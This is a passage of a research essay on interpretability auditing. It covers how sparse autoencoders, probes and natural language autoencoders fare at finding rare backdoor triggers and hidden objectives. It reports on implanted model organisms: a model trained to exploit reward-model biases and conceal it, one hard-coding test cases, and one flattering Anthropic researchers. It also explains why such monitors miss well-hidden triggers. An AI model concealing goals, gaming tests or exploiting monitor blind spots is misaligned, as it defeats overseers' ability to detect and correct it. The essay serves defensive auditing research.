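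Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs have fewer of these gaps. However, *HiPACE* (2026), a theoretical study of absorption, derives that, under simplifying assumptions, one of the more specific latents in a Matryoshka SAE fires on a token only if it reduces the squared error there by more than the penalty for one more active latent. A concept that differs only slightly from a broader one would then appear as the broader one, however often it occurred. An analyst would see something similar in the web-trained SAE that represented refusal mainly through a latent for harmful subjects.

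### What the reconstruction leaves out

If a concept's direction is missing from the reconstruction, it is still in the error. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this error in SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map from the activation to the error, which explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. A similar fit predicted the error's size better, usually explaining 70% to 95% of its variance.

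The predictable part seems to contain more of the concepts the SAE has not yet learned. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew at a fixed sparsity, so nearly all the improvement came from the predictable part shrinking. The team also trained a new SAE on each part. The one trained on the predictable part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the other, and its latents were about 5 percentage points more interpretable. These differences are modest, so the split probably doesn't cleanly separate missing concepts from everything else.

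The model uses the information in both parts. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction inside Gemma 2 9B, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the part's size. Better use of the existing latents recovers little of this information. A slower search for a good combination of latents on each token, instead of relying on the encoder, reduced the unexplained variance by only 3 to 5%.

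An auditor could train a second dictionary on the first one's error to look for missing concepts, but its loss would again be an average over tokens. It would tend to learn the most common concepts that the first dictionary left out, and many of those would be more common than a one-in-a-billion phrase. The study provides little evidence about such phrases because it used about 247,000 tokens, which have roughly a 1 in 4,000 chance of containing one.

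Looking for tokens with unusually large errors would not help much either. If the phrase's arrow accounts for 1% of the activation's squared length, the 0.23 that the three latents miss is 0.23% of that squared length. The Claude dictionaries left up to 35% of the variance unexplained, so the phrase would raise a typical squared error by less than 1%. Errors on ordinary tokens differ by much more than that. Larger and smaller SAEs also had large errors on mostly the same tokens, so the largest errors would mostly be on tokens that are hard for any SAE.

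### Probes for a known concept

Researchers who know which concept they are looking for can train a probe instead of using a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. A probe is a simple classifier that learns from labeled activations to detect whether a concept is present. Researchers can write the example texts themselves, so the concept's frequency in ordinary text does not matter.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether probes work better on SAE latents than on the model's activations. Their 113 tasks, run mainly on Gemma 2 9B, ranged from recognizing front-page headlines to detecting ungrammatical sentences. For each task they chose the best method on validation data, once with SAE probes included and once without. Including SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance at any number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, or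 when as few as 5% of the examples contained the concept. SAE probes did better than the other methods on only 2.2% of the datasets.

Probes that used 128 latents were more accurate than probes that used 16, while the width of the dictionary made relatively little difference. We would expect this if many of the concepts were spread over several latents. It suggests that a dictionary can contain information about a concept that has no latent of its own. But extracting that information took labeled examples, and with those examples a probe on the raw activations did at least as well.

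A concept present in 5% of examples is 50 million times as common as one that occurs once in a billion tokens. For the rarer concept, a probe that wrongly flags 1 token in 10,000 would produce 100,000 false alarms for every real occurrence. A text search for an exact phrase is more accurate than a probe and takes less compute. Probes are more useful for concepts that no list of words can define, such as an intention to deceive.

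### Common concepts behind rare triggers

A trigger may cause a behavior that involves a much more common concept than the trigger itself. A model that sabotages code after a secret phrase probably represents insecure code while writing it, and even a fairly small dictionary could have a latent for insecure code. The toxic persona latent in GPT-4o is a likely example. Kantamneni and colleagues also cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which probes detected artificial sleeper agents. On this view, an auditor can ignore the trigger and look for signs of the behavior inside the model.

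The saving could be large when a model hides what it is doing. Let s be the chance that the internal concept becomes active, and that the auditor recognizes it, once the trigger is present. Watching the concept for a 95% chance of seeing it takes

3/(f·s)

tokens, compared with 3/(f·q) for a test that judges only the output. Suppose the sabotage is subtle enough that q is 0.01, but s is 0.9. For a one-in-a-billion trigger, the auditor then needs about 3.3 billion tokens instead of 300 billion.

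But f is still in the formula. If the concept stays inactive until the trigger appears, no latent or probe for it, however accurate, will fire on text without the trigger. A latent for a common concept also fires often in ordinary text. If the latent for insecure code fires on 1 in 100,000 tokens, it fires about 10,000 times there for each occurrence of the trigger.

Watching common concepts is easier to justify once a model is in use, because an attacker then has to supply the trigger. It is also easier to justify for hidden goals that influence the model on ordinary inputs, since the auditor doesn't have to wait for a rare phrase.

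### Finding a latent that exists

Even a dictionary that has the right latent helps only if someone finds and understands that latent. Suppose a language model reads the labels of 12 million latents and marks 0.1% of them as suspicious. At five minutes each, checking those 12,000 latents would take 1,000 hours.

The right latent will be among them only if its label is accurate. In the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, one latent separated Italian subjects from others almost perfectly, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another latent was accurately labeled as mentions of living rooms but worked mainly in English. Its score fell from 0.99 to 0.64 on French translations, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

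Instead of reading the whole list of latents, auditors can run the model on some prompts and look only at the latents that fire. The agent in *AuditBench*, for example, could request the 50 strongest latents at each token of 50 generic prompts, after a language model had discarded tokens whose latents had no common theme. This filter removes noise, but it could also remove a token where one important latent fires among unrelated ones.

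SAEs gave the agent little benefit overall. Using conversation alone, it identified the hidden behavior in 35.5% of runs. Its best tool, varied prompts from another model, raised this to 58%. Three of the hidden behaviors show what the latents could and could not contribute:

- One model was biased against regulating AI. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs by conversation and in 8 of 16 with the SAE, whose latents for AI governance suggested what to ask about. Two of the tools that used only inputs and outputs led to success in 15 of 16.
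- Another model cheated on impossible coding problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. Latents for the format of programming contests fired, but the agent went on asking generic questions about puzzles and code.
- A third gave only positive feedback to users who were Anthropic researchers, and behaved normally with everyone else. No tool for examining the model's internals helped. When the agent had the model write the user's messages, many of the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the behavior had been implanted.

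The third behavior is the closest to a triggered one. The internal tools probably failed because they were used on activations from generic prompts, which didn't suggest that the user was an Anthropic researcher.

### The hidden-objectives audit

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a game that is the best-known test of whether auditors can use such tools. Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams that did not know the objective to investigate. Three of the four found it, according to *AuditBench*.

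The objective was to do whatever would score highly with a reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the researchers built the model, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. They first trained it on invented documents about a fictional research paper from Oxford, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly have, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. To win, an auditor has to discover that the model is knowingly exploiting flaws in reward models, not just notice a symptom such as the chocolate.

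Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* repeated the game in 2025 with AI agents instead of human teams. A single agent won 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to winning. In one run, the agent suspected from the interpretability results that the model recommends bottled water too often, and then confirmed it.

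Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents in this earlier work could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training text left out the invented documents. They think success depended crucially on access to incriminating training data, and suggest that the SAE may have worked mainly as a complicated way of searching for it.

Their own audit used an SAE trained only on generic text. The SAE revealed latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for reward-model bias itself, and it did not reliably help the agents in any combination with other tools. This is consistent with a frequency floor, since recipes with chocolate are surely more common in ordinary text than discussions of biased reward models. But the team counted neither, so frequency is only one possible explanation.

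Searching the right training data was much more effective. Agents that could search only the pretraining text often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately. Agents that could search all of the training data did worse, because they tended to assume the problem came from the later stages of training and looked there.

### Descriptions instead of latents

The same 2026 audit tested natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which have no fixed list of latents. An NLA consists of two language models. The first writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction, and the NLAs in the study accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance. Descriptions can combine common words in new ways, so a rare concept does not need a latent of its own.

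Agents with an NLA could discover the hidden objective without access to the training data. Some descriptions called the model's odd answers examples of "known reward model biases", and some included the fictional Oxford study, although it never appeared in the NLA's own training text. The team had built the NLA from copies of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained this knowledge. Descriptions from NLAs at a later layer included particular biases but not the general concept.

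This is good evidence that a method can reveal a concept absent from the method's training text. It is weaker evidence about rare triggers, because the model represented reward-model biases even on generic prompts. The relevant descriptions appeared most often at the marker that opens the model's turn, which occurs in every conversation.

The same is true of a test in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which applied NLAs, without retraining, to fine-tuned models whose outputs contained hints about a secret word but never the word itself. The word appeared in the descriptions at 14% to 27% of positions. Even at the lower rate, reading the descriptions at 20 positions would reveal the word with 95% probability if the positions were independent. But the word was relevant throughout the conversation.

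*Activation Oracles* (2025) takes a related approach by training a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. On two of three auditing tasks, these oracles matched or beat the best methods that used only inputs and outputs. However, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) shows that further training can make an oracle fail on specific concepts.

Audits of models with implanted behaviors may also overstate how well any of these methods would work on a well-hidden trigger. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an agent investigated 163 models with planted biases. When the agent had no tools for examining a model's internals, its success correlated strongly with how often the model put its bias into words (rank correlation 0.79). A model with a well-hidden trigger would give no such hints until the trigger appeared.

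A description can also identify an activation without explaining it well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes classified the same activations more accurately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that natural language autoencoders make false claims about the text at a substantial rate, although their claims about its general theme are more reliable than those about specific details.

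NLAs may have a similar frequency problem, because their training also minimizes an average reconstruction error. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs for the open model Qwen3-8B and tested them throughout training. All the scores rose at first, but some later fell while the reconstruction kept improving. For example, the descriptions became less useful for telling when a book was written. The researchers suggest that training may replace such information with details that reduce the error more. They did not test whether this affects rare concepts more than common ones.

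The amount of text to generate is a further obstacle. The descriptions in the hidden-objectives audit could be almost 500 tokens long. At that length, describing each of the 3 billion tokens needed to encounter a one-in-a-billion trigger would require writing about 1.5 trillion tokens. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of descriptions by averaging the activations of neighboring tokens and describing the average. Averaging made it easier to tell when the model had invented a fact, as long as the averaged span was no longer than the invented passage. But it made a secret word harder to recover, because most of the information about the word was at one point in the conversation.

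A trigger that the model recognizes on a single token would have the same problem. Windows of 64 tokens reduce the total to about 23 billion tokens of text, but if the rest of the activity is unrelated from one token to the next, the trigger's share of the squared length also falls about 64-fold.
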